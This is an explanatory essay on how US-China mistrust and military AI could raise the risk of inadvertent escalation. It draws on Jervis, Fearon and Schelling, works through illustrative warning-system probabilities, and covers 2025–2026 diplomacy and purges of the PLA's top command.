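# US-China mistrust and the risk of inadvertent escalation from military AI

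## Inadvertent escalation, military AI and relations between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side in a confrontation deliberately takes a step without realizing that it will cross a line that matters to the other. Strategists have studied it since the Cold War because it could lead to a war that neither government chose. It has become a pressing concern again for the United States and China because each suspects the other's long-term aims and is bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into its armed forces. AI may shorten the time for decisions and add new ways for a machine or its user to err. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, commands them as chairman of the Central Military Commission.

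### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or reach of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In a hypothetical encounter, an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate are shadowing each other in the South China Sea. The frigate's captain, on orders, fires a warning shot to raise the stakes and make the Americans leave. This is one form of escalation, called deliberate escalation, because the captain knows which line the shot crosses and intends to cross it.

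Suppose instead that the destroyer's captain, as a precaution, switches on the ship's missile-guidance radar to locate the frigate more precisely. The frigate's crew has learned to treat that radar as a sign that a missile is about to follow, so it fires first. This escalation is inadvertent, because the American captain acted on purpose but did not expect the Chinese to see the act as escalation. Escalation is accidental when it starts from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, a collision or an unauthorised act. For example, the destroyer's steering might fail, causing it to ram the frigate and drown sailors.

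These categories are easier to distinguish in theory than at sea. A Chinese captain who sees the destroyer swing towards the frigate cannot tell whether its rudder has jammed or it is attacking, and may deliberately fire in response to an accident.

A miscalculation is a decision based on a wrong estimate of the other side's intentions, strength or likely response. In the radar case, the American captain miscalculated how the Chinese crew would react. But miscalculation can also lead to deliberate escalation, as when a government starts a war wrongly believing that nobody will help the victim.

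The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A threat of retaliation may stop a government that is weighing an attack. It does little to stop a captain who does not know he is close to crossing a red line, and it can make things worse if it looks like preparation for a strike. For such cases governments have confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy or ease communication between rivals, such as advance notice of an exercise or a hotline. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, these measures date from the Cold War and rest on the interest that even adversaries share in avoiding accidental or inadvertent war.

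### Three kinds of military AI

Most current military AI uses machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software depends heavily on the examples it learned from, and there are none from a war between the United States and China. The term "military AI" covers tools with little in common, so it helps to sort them by what they do.

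A decision-support system sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options, but a human makes the decision. In a crisis, it could wrongly identify a routine naval exercise as the start of an attack, and a commander might have only minutes to accept or reject that assessment.

Other software controls vehicles. An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard, though a person may steer it remotely. It is an autonomous system only if, once activated, it selects some of its own actions without further human input. In a crisis, an autonomous boat could turn towards a warship without an order from any officer, and the warship's crew would have to guess whether someone had ordered the turn.

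Warning and tracking systems search radar, sonar and satellite data for missile launches or for an opponent's hidden submarines and mobile launchers. In a crisis, such a system could report an attack that is not happening, or track one side's launchers so closely that its leaders feel pressure to fire their missiles before the launchers are destroyed.

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), a Center for a New American Security study by Jacob Stokes, Alexander Sullivan and Noah Greene, describes five pathways through which military AI could raise the risk of war. These are decision-making, uncrewed vehicles, surveillance, command and communications networks, and the chance that many separate improvements would add up to a Chinese military edge. The last pathway would work over years by shifting the balance of power, and would not require a crisis.

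None of this establishes that AI makes war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also presents the opposing case, that armed forces want equipment that works and test it before they rely on it, and that leaders dislike any arrangement that limits their options in a conflict. There is too little evidence from real nuclear systems to settle the matter. The essay is mainly about nuclear weapons, with which armed forces are most cautious. They would probably be less cautious with cheap, expendable drone boats.

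### What each government suspects

The best-known statement of the mistrust between the two countries, *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), predates the present boom in AI. In it, Kenneth Lieberthal, an American scholar of China at the Brookings Institution, and Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar of the United States at Peking University, each set out the view held in his own capital, and neither edited the other's half. By "strategic distrust" they meant a belief that the other side will pursue its long-term goals at the expense of one's own core interests. "Strategic" here means long-term rather than military. In a Brookings interview, *U.S.-China Strategic Distrust a Major Problem* (2012), Lieberthal spoke of what each side expects the other to do over ten or fifteen years.

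Such a belief can persist despite frequent friendly contact. By January 2012, Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama had met ten times, and their governments held more than sixty regular dialogues a year. Lieberthal and Wang still judged that distrust was growing.

According to Wang, Chinese leaders believed that the United States wanted above all to preserve its dominance and would therefore try to hold China back. They saw American talk of democracy and human rights as a tool to undermine Party rule. They also resented Washington for continuing to sell advanced weapons to Taiwan while relations between Beijing and Taipei were improving. American ships and aircraft patrolled so near the Chinese coast that the PLA's leaders considered the patrols a deliberate provocation. Many Chinese officials also thought that long-term trends favored China. The American economy was eight times the size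 of China's in 2003 but less than three times its size by 2012.

Lieberthal described a more hopeful mood in Washington, where most senior officials still believed in a constructive relationship. They worried that Beijing saw the relationship as zero-sum and that the PLA was buying weapons, including an anti-carrier missile, evidently for use against American forces. Chinese secrecy made Beijing's intentions harder to judge. In January 2011, the PLA flew a new stealth fighter for the first time just as Defense Secretary Robert Gates arrived in Beijing to restart high-level military talks. Many American officials took the flight as an insult, but they did not know how closely, if at all, the PLA had coordinated it with China's civilian leaders.

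Lieberthal and Wang saw little prospect of changing one root of the distrust, the difference in political traditions and values. They had more hope of improving each government's poor understanding of how the other makes policy, and of easing the strains caused by the narrowing gap in power. That hope has since weakened, and Lieberthal's picture of Washington in particular has become less accurate. In *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, Bonny Lin and Brian Hart of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, trace the change in US defense strategy. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy made long-term competition with China and Russia its principal concern, and the 2022 strategy put competition with China first.

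Mistrust also reinforces itself. Lieberthal warned that governments hedge against the worst case, and that these hedges tend to become the main policy. Scholars call the resulting spiral a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to feel safer make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. *After the Parade* (Thompson 2025) applied the idea to the PLA's parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. Washington saw the parade as a sign that China was committed to using force for political ends, and strengthened its deterrence in response. The two armed forces had too little regular contact to soften the effect.

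Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing finds the same pattern in AI. The United States restricts exports of critical technologies to China in the name of national security. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) writes that China sees those restrictions as an effort to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Both sides may be sincere, which is part of why the dilemma is hard to escape.

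### Why Taiwan is the likeliest cause of war

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) names Taiwan as the most likely cause of a full-scale, possibly nuclear, war between the two countries. The island governs itself, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. In *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, Wang (2026) called the question an internal affair and reunification a "historic mission" of the Communist Party, language that leaves Beijing little room to bargain away its claim.

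The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it sells weapons to the island and has traditionally declined to say whether it would fight to defend it. Taiwan is also part of the First Island Chain, a string of territory off the Asian mainland that includes Japan and the Philippines. American forces plan to use the chain to block any Chinese attack. If the United States did not defend Taiwan, its allies in the chain would question whether it would keep its promises to them.

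Chinese and American forces could also clash over the islands that Japan administers and China claims, or over reefs in the South China Sea, but both leaderships could probably settle for less than they wanted there. Each would find it very hard to back down over Taiwan, where the forces are already close together because the PLA regularly exercises around the island. American ambiguity about defending Taiwan may well restrain both Beijing and Taipei. But Beijing also has to guess where the American red line is, and inadvertent escalation begins with wrong guesses of that kind.

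### Relations in 2025 and 2026

The public tone between the two governments has changed a great deal in eighteen months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, that China was "rehearsing for the real deal" of an invasion of Taiwan and that the threat "could be imminent". *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military* (Nye and Sun, 2026) compares those remarks with his speech there a year later, when he called relations "better than they've been in many years". According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth was the first Pentagon chief in more than a decade to leave Taiwan out of the conference speech.

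Between the two speeches, President Donald Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and American and Chinese defence officials held their annual policy talks in December. At the talks, the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) supported wider contact between the two armed forces to help calm a crisis.

On 23 January 2026 the Pentagon published a new National Defense Strategy, which sets its priorities. It puts the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China second. The stated goal is "not to dominate China; nor is it to strangle or humiliate them", and Lin and Hart point out that earlier officials had offered such reassurances only in private. The strategy does not mention Taiwan directly. One of its first practical steps on China is a wider range of communication with the PLA.

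In the sentence just before this reassurance, however, the Pentagon cited the speed, scale and quality of China's "historic military buildup", as Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) noted. The strategy also commits American forces to a "denial" defence along the First Island Chain, meaning a posture that would make an attack fail instead of punishing it afterwards. To Swaine, the aim of a "favorable" balance of power in the region implies that Washington still intends to contain China through superior strength. A scholar at the China Institute of International Studies, whom Lin and Hart quote, reached much the same conclusion, arguing that the rhetoric had softened but the United States had not abandoned its efforts to contain China.

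Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026 and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" has the fairly narrow meaning of a balance in which neither side feels a need to start or escalate a war, so that war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. The summit phrase is Chinese in origin and much looser. According to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, it concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi explained it as mostly cooperation, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and a peace that both countries can expect to last. Xi also warned Trump that if the two governments mishandled Taiwan, they would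 have "clashes and even conflicts". A day later, Wang Yi added that each side must respect the other's "core interests", a term that for Beijing includes Taiwan.

The White House adopted the phrase and presented the summit mainly as a set of practical deals. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". That ambiguity is useful only until someone has to apply the phrase. If Beijing believes it has won a promise of restraint over Taiwan and Washington believes it has made none, Beijing could see an ordinary arms sale as a betrayal. Swaine complains that neither government has published a framework that ties political assurances to restraint the other could verify. In November the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts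 to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Like the defence strategy, Hegseth's 2026 speech was both conciliatory and wary towards China. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue*, Hegseth (2026) welcomed the Beijing formula and said that American officials were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often, partly to "reduce the risk of miscalculation". He also spoke of "rightful alarm" at China's military build-up and announced plans to spend $1.5 trillion on defence, up from $1 trillion the year before.

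Some commentators in both countries were skeptical of the warmth. *Does Pete Hegseth's volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?* (2026), a commentary published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, compared Hegseth to a Sichuan opera performer who switches masks in an instant. Nye and Sun argue that the calm gives Xi cover to rebuild a high command from which he has removed most of the senior generals, and that the next American administration will face a stronger PLA as a result.

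Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi greeted Trump at the airport, a courtesy he had shown no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The year's earlier meetings had produced a framework for tariff cuts worth $30 billion, a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a promise of better communication about the risks of AI. But the Shenzhen meeting took place amid fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and Xi again told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought that Trump had gained little from the three summits and that Xi had improved his international standing.

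The warmth and the mistrust are both real. Summits deal with current business such as tariffs, farm exports and the date of the next visit, and the two governments get along better on these matters than they did in early 2025. Strategic mistrust concerns what the other side will do in ten or fifteen years with the forces it is building now, and the meetings have settled very little about that. The calm also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, a few months before the end of the three years for which Xi first offered the new formula as a guide.

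## How mistrust changes the reading of an ambiguous signal

In the 2010s, Michael Swaine helped organise a closed-door crisis simulation, funded by the U.S. military, in which American and Chinese teams played out a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. At one point the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the dispute, expecting to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed. Swaine recalls that its members thought the carrier was now harder to hit and in an ideal place to launch attacks.

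Both readings were plausible. Carrier aircraft can strike from hundreds of miles away, so an admiral might pull the ship back either to calm the dispute or to prepare to join it. Each team interpreted the move based on what it already believed about American intentions.

American players have made the same kind of mistake about Chinese moves. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), the Chinese side moved intercontinental ballistic missiles from their garrisons into hiding to protect them. The American side learned of this through intelligence, mistook it for a deliberate show of resolve, and responded by sending ballistic-missile submarines to sea.

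Two games prove little about how real governments would behave, since the players risk neither their lives nor their countries. But a game lets observers compare what one team meant with what the other team understood, which is rarely possible during a real crisis. In *Avoiding the Abyss*, Swaine (2024) blames such misunderstandings for needless escalation and thinks a hotline alone would not prevent them.

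### Why the two sides see different things

The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed much of the theory of such misreadings during the Cold War. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he proposed that decision-makers tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He drew on an experiment in which two psychologists briefly showed playing cards to participants. Some cards were the wrong colour, such as a red spade, and participants took longer to recognise these and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had correctly identified one wrong-coloured card, they recognised others much faster.

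A country's reputation also affects how others interpret its actions. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen believed that the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was planning further aggression, although his main aim was to preserve the existing order. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like the earlier ones that had prepared the way for war.

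Jervis suggested that senders who have spent a long time working out a plan tend to assume its message will be obvious to others. The American team knew why it had moved the carrier, but the Chinese team had not heard the Americans' discussion. Such misunderstandings occur even within one government. In November 1941 Washington warned the army commander at Pearl Harbor to expect "hostile action", meaning an attack from outside. The commander was mainly worried about sabotage and thought Washington meant that.

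Better communication would correct some of these errors. It would do less about the security dilemma, because that fear is based on what weapons can do. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder can put bars on the windows without frightening anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, whatever the British intended.

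Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma make it worse. They know their own weapons are for defence and assume the other side knows it too. When the other side objects or arms itself in response, they conclude that it must be planning aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way before the Senate in 1949, when he said that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember the biblical warning that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

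Jervis also explained that a state can wait for clearer evidence if it could survive a surprise attack, but has reason to act on the first ambiguous sign if it might not. In his account, a state also reacts more quickly and strongly if it already regards its rival as a menace.

### Why governments cannot simply ask

In principle, Washington and Beijing could ask each other what a move means. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) considered why this so often fails, even between governments that reason well. In his example, two states are in dispute over $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them $20, so each expects $30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Because wars are costly, such bargains should almost always exist, so a theory of war has to explain why governments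 miss them.

One of Fearon's answers is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other. It may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, or hide its strength to protect its war plans. The other side knows this and discounts what it hears. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was genuine, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

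A message is more convincing if sending it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not make. Mobilising troops is a credible sign of resolve for this reason, but it also brings war closer. Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, but the same reasoning applies to reassurance. The American team gave up little by moving the carrier, which was still able to fight, so a team planning an attack could have made the same move. Sending the carrier home would have been far more convincing, because an attacker would want to keep it within range.

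### How two governments can draw opposite conclusions from one alarm

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much the earlier belief matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system detects 90% of real attacks and also sounds on 5% of the occasions when there is no attack. Two governments have this system and know exactly how reliable it is. Before any alarm, the trusting government thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is attacking, while the suspicious government puts the chance at 10%.

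Across 1,000 such occasions, the trusting government would expect 10 real attacks, of which the system would detect 9. It would also expect about 50 false alarms from the other 990 occasions. Only 9 of roughly 59 alarms would be real, so when the alarm sounds, the trusting government should put the chance of an attack at about 15%.

The suspicious government expects 100 real attacks, of which the system would detect 90, and 45 false alarms from the other 900 occasions. For this government, 90 alarms in 135 would be real, which is about 67%. In general, if *q* is the chance of attack before the alarm, the chance afterwards is:

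0.9*q* / (0.9*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*))

Given the same evidence, the trusting government decides that the alarm is probably false, and the suspicious one decides that an attack is probably under way. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Jervis likewise warned against treating suspicion as irrational, since someone who believes that a rival is aggressive has good reason to be wary of what it does. If there is an error, it lies in what a government believed before the alarm. If the true chance of attack was 1% all along, the suspicious government would believe that two alarms in three were real, when fewer than one in six were.

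The same arithmetic explains why the carrier's move left each side with the belief it started with. An alarm is strong evidence of an attack because it is 18 times as likely during an attack as at other times. But if a friendly admiral and a hostile one are about equally likely to pull a carrier back, the move should not change anyone's mind.

A second alarm would raise even the trusting government's estimate from 15% to about 77%, but only if the two alarms were independent. If both came from programs trained on similar data, one unusual event might set off a false alarm in both, and the second alarm would add very little evidence.

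### When striking first looks worthwhile

Believing that an attack is likely is not yet a reason to strike. A government also has to weigh what it would lose by being wrong in either direction. Let *C* be the cost of an unneeded strike, which would start a war with a rival that was not attacking. Let *B* be the loss that a government avoids by moving first against a real attack. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, a first strike saves *pB* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average. It looks worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which happens when *p* is above the threshold:

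*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave an equivalent condition in a footnote to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He compared the odds of an attack with the ratio of the loss from wrongly attacking to the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

If an unneeded strike would do three times as much harm as moving first would prevent (*C* = 3, *B* = 1), the threshold is 75%. The suspicious government, at 67%, is below it and does not strike. Suppose the rival then acquires faster weapons, so that moving first would prevent twice as much harm and *B* rises to 2. The threshold drops to 60%, and the same alarm is enough to trigger a strike, even though neither the warning system nor the government's trust in its rival has changed.

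Faster weapons also lower the level of suspicion at which an alarm could lead to a strike. If the threshold fell from 75% to 60%, a government would strike after one alarm if it had already put the chance of attack above one in thirteen, rather than one in seven. Military AI could have this effect if it shortened the time between detecting a target and hitting it. And if operators rely too heavily on a machine's output, they will treat its alarms as stronger evidence than they are.

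A more accurate warning system does not necessarily make everyone safer. If engineers halve the rate of false alarms to 2.5% and the system still catches 90% of attacks, there are half as many false alarms, but each alarm is more believable.

| Belief in attack before the alarm | Belief after an alarm (5% false-alarm rate) | Belief after an alarm (2.5% false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 27% |
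| 10% | 67% | 80% |

With the threshold at 75%, the suspicious government would not have acted on any alarm from the old system, but it would act on every alarm from the new one, because 80% is above the threshold. Out of 1,000 occasions, the old system would have produced 45 false alarms and no mistaken strikes. The new one would produce about 22 false alarms, any of which could start a war. By the government's own estimates, switching to the new system is worthwhile because it would also prevent many real attacks. If the government has overestimated the danger from its rival, the switch is much worse than it thinks.

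A better sensor does not always have this effect. With the threshold at 60%, the suspicious government was already acting on every alarm, so halving the false alarms would halve its mistaken strikes. The absence of an alarm can also reduce suspicion. Even with the older system, an hour without one should lower the suspicious government's estimate from 10% to about 1%. The danger is greatest when an improvement makes a government start acting on alarms it used to ignore.

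### How each side's fear feeds the other's

The rival also has a warning system and suspicions of its own, which the analysis so far has left out by treating it only as attacking or not attacking. Schelling's 1958 analysis of surprise attack begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or because he fears that the other fears being shot.

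Schelling found that, between two calculating players, such fears do not keep building on each other to the point of attack. In his main example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, being its victim at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each also knows that the other might attack irrationally or by mistake. If the chance of this is 20% on both sides, neither chooses to attack, but if it rises above 50% on either side, both do. When it is below 50% on both sides, neither has reason to strike in self-defence and each can see this, so further layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing. Small changes in weapons or beliefs therefore do not change the players' choices until one of them crosses the threshold.

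Fears build on each other when people react by degrees. If a householder confronts a burglar, the householder's nervousness makes him a little more likely to shoot, which makes the burglar more nervous, which in turn alarms the householder further. Schelling showed that calm, rational governments can end up in the same spiral if their warning systems are imperfect. Radar operators have to decide how much evidence they need before they treat a blip as an attacking plane rather than a seagull. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely has reason to demand less evidence, so it will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms. Its rival then faces a greater danger of mistaken attack and has reason to make the same adjustment. Both end up less safe than if they had agreed not to change their systems.

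An agreement on standards of evidence is hard to enforce, because neither side can observe what standard the other will apply in an emergency. Enforcement is probably at least as hard when the standard is a software setting. Schelling suggested that governments could instead make their own forces visibly less capable of surprise attack. A rich country might even gain by paying for its enemy's warning system. But he cautioned that some technical improvements in warning systems would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

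In a 1960 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling argued that accidents cause wars only through the decisions they trigger. Governments therefore need ways to restrain their decisions after an accident, in addition to ways to prevent one.

### Are pre-emptive wars too rare to worry about?

Few wars appear to have started because a state feared an imminent attack, as the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen" (1995). According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay argues that such wars are rare because governments can seldom be sure whether a rival's military preparations are for attack or defence, so they wait. In the calculation above, their estimates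 seldom reach the threshold.

This is good evidence that a single false alarm in peacetime is unlikely to start a war between the United States and China, but weaker evidence about a crisis over Taiwan. One of Reiter's three cases is the Korean War, the only war in which American and Chinese Communist armies have fought each other. Fearon notes that people commonly attribute that war to miscalculation, because Washington misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea.

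The advantage of striking first can also contribute to wars that aren't considered pre-emptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching text, agrees that this advantage rarely outweighs the costs of fighting, but says it still leaves less room for a bargain. In Fearon's dispute over $100, suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Each side then expects $40 from a first strike, so a peaceful split must give each side between $40 and $60, rather than between $30 and $70. If striking first raised the chance to 70%, there would be no room left for a bargain.

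Most decisions in a crisis are much smaller than a decision to go to war. A captain who shoots down an approaching drone by mistake has destroyed a machine, but one who wrongly lets it through may lose the ship. If the captain considers the second error nine times as bad as the first, firing is justified once the chance that the drone is attacking exceeds 10%. Even the trusting government's estimate of 15% would justify firing. A war that grew out of several such decisions might not be counted as pre-emptive.

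The long peace between the nuclear powers is similarly hard to interpret. None of the Cold War's proxy wars grew into a war between the great powers, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the risk was high throughout, and that governments managed it, sometimes only just, by communicating with each other and having hours to decide. They expect AI to put pressure on those safeguards, though they allow that AI tools for crisis management could help preserve them. A long record of survival is some evidence of safety, although, as Schelling remarked, someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has not shown that the game is safe. Nobody knows how much of the record to credit to skill, to luck or to a danger that was smaller than it seemed.

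### Do leaders become more careful as war approaches?

Jervis observed that most statesmen know war is unpredictable and hesitate even when they expect a quick victory. In the formula, this caution means a higher *C*. If an unneeded strike would do nine times as much harm as moving first would prevent, the threshold is 90%, and even the suspicious government with the better sensor will wait. Between two nuclear powers, the harm from an unneeded strike could be far greater than that. Some simulations support this. On the first day of Brookings' *Simulation of a Crisis in the Taiwan Strait*, a military accident killed several people, but the players did not escalate.

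Caution probably makes a sudden, deliberate move to all-out war unlikely. It helps less against inadvertent escalation, because the acts that were misread in the carrier and missile simulations were themselves cautious. The American team pulled a ship back, and the Chinese side hid its missiles to protect them. For this reason, Schelling expected the chance of an inadvertent war to rise in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert and each knows that the other may strike first.

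Leaders also do not control everything their side does. In the late 1880s, while Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa, their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other's behaviour was official policy, so both became more suspicious. Leaders sometimes accept a risk of war on purpose because, as Fearon showed, a threat that carries no risk is not credible. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, adds that his conditions make war possible but do not determine when it happens. Two very similar crises could therefore end differently, partly by chance.

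### What if the mistrust is justified?

Jervis did not believe that rivals would get along if only they understood each other, though theories of misperception can give that impression. He noted that Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Nazi Germany than Neville Chamberlain. Both fitted the news to what they already thought, and Churchill happened to be right. Many British leaders believed that misunderstandings had caused the First World War, so they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances. Their policy was well designed for avoiding needless conflict with a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order, but Hitler wanted to overturn that order, and the policy contributed to the destruction of Europe.

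Jervis concluded that the Cold War dispute between advocates of reassurance and advocates of deterrence was really about what the Soviet Union wanted. Much of the American argument about China is likewise about what China wants. Beijing and Washington also have a conflict of interests over Taiwan that would remain even if each read the other's signals perfectly.

But a government can judge its rival's long-term aims correctly and still misread what the rival is doing now. Beijing could be determined to take Taiwan eventually but have no plan to attack this week, and when an alarm sounds, the chance of an attack now is what matters. Even if the suspicious government's 10% estimate is exactly right, one alarm in three is false. A conflict of interests also does not explain why two governments would fight when a bargain would leave both better off. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*,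 an assessment of Jervis's work, the security dilemma gives the spiral of hostility a rational basis, so states with compatible basic goals can end up at war even if no one acts foolishly.

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is frightened or aggressive risks provoking a frightened rival if it is firm and encouraging an aggressive one if it offers reassurance. Jervis thought cooperation was easiest when a state could withstand being wrong about this. If American and Chinese forces could each survive a first strike, both governments would lose less by waiting, so they could take the time to check an alarm even if they did not trust each other.

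## Secrecy and purges at the top of the Chinese military

To check an alarm, a government usually has to ask someone on the other side who knows what is happening and has the authority to stop it. Foreign governments have fewer such people to ask in China than a few years ago. The Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the PLA, had seven members in 2022. By October 2026 it had two: Xi Jinping and General Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in political work and anti-corruption investigations rather than in commanding troops.

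### Who commands the PLA

The Central Military Commission (CMC) is a Communist Party body. The Chinese state has a commission of the same name, normally with the same members, so Beijing has to remove a disgraced general from both. Xi Jinping is chairman and the only civilian in the upper ranks of the armed forces. Under what the Party calls the "chairman responsibility system", he makes the final decisions.

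Xi reorganised the commission about a decade ago, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a collection of essays by PLA specialists. He kept two vice chairmen and four other members: the chief of the Joint Staff Department (which plans operations), the defence minister, and the officers in charge of political work and discipline. The commission sends orders to five theatre commands, each of which would run a war in its region. The Eastern Theatre Command faces Taiwan. Every major headquarters has a commander and a political commissar, who makes sure it stays loyal to the Party.

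Xi could easily change this structure because the Party's constitution does not list the posts that carry a seat on the commission. The commission had 11 members in 2004.

Outsiders can see very little of how the commission works, and even routine announcements give few details. Xinhua's English report *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) is one sentence long and doesn't name either officer, though other state media did. General He Weidong, one of the two vice chairmen, disappeared from public view in March 2025, and the Party did not announce his expulsion until October.

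Analysts therefore track which officers miss official meetings. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* that 14 generals and 5 lieutenant generals were unexpectedly absent from a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in October 2025. Absence is an imperfect sign that an officer has been purged. Wang Qiang, the commander of the Central Theatre, went missing and reappeared before losing his post. The defence minister, Dong Jun, seems to have come under investigation but kept his position.

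### The purge since 2023

The current purge began in the Rocket Force, the service that operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. In late July 2023 the Central Military Commission's equipment department asked for tips about corrupt procurement going back to October 2017. Days later Xi replaced the Rocket Force's commander and commissar with officers from the navy and air force. That December nine senior officers, including two former Rocket Force commanders, lost their seats in the national legislature. Investigators also pursued executives at the state companies that build missiles. There were rumours of missiles filled with water instead of fuel. By early 2026 Xi had purged all four of the service's past commanders.

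The scandal brought down two defence ministers. Li Shangfu had run the equipment department during most of the period under investigation, and his predecessor as minister, Wei Fenghe, had been the Rocket Force's first commander. The Party expelled both on 27 June 2024 for taking bribes, among other offences. In May 2026 they received suspended death sentences, which Chinese courts usually commute to life imprisonment.

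By then the purge had spread well beyond the missile force. Miao Hua, who ran political work and so had great influence over promotions, came under investigation in November 2024. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine officers, including Miao and He Weidong.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang's fall was the most surprising. His father had been a close friend of Xi's father, Xi had kept Zhang on past the usual retirement age, and he was the most senior officer with combat experience, having fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam. The PLA's newspaper accused the two men of having "seriously trampled on and undermined" the chairman responsibility system.

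The formal process of removing Zhang and Liu took nine months. The legislature's standing committee removed them from the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. The Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, expelled them on 21 September. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes for promotions. Their cases went to military prosecutors, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsions in late October.

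| Member of the 2022 commission | Main post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice chairman | Investigation announced January 2026; expulsion September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Last seen March 2025; expulsion October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister from March 2023 | Dismissal October 2023; suspended death sentence May 2026 |
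| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Investigation announced January 2026; expulsion September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Investigation from November 2024; expulsion October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline until July 2026 | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

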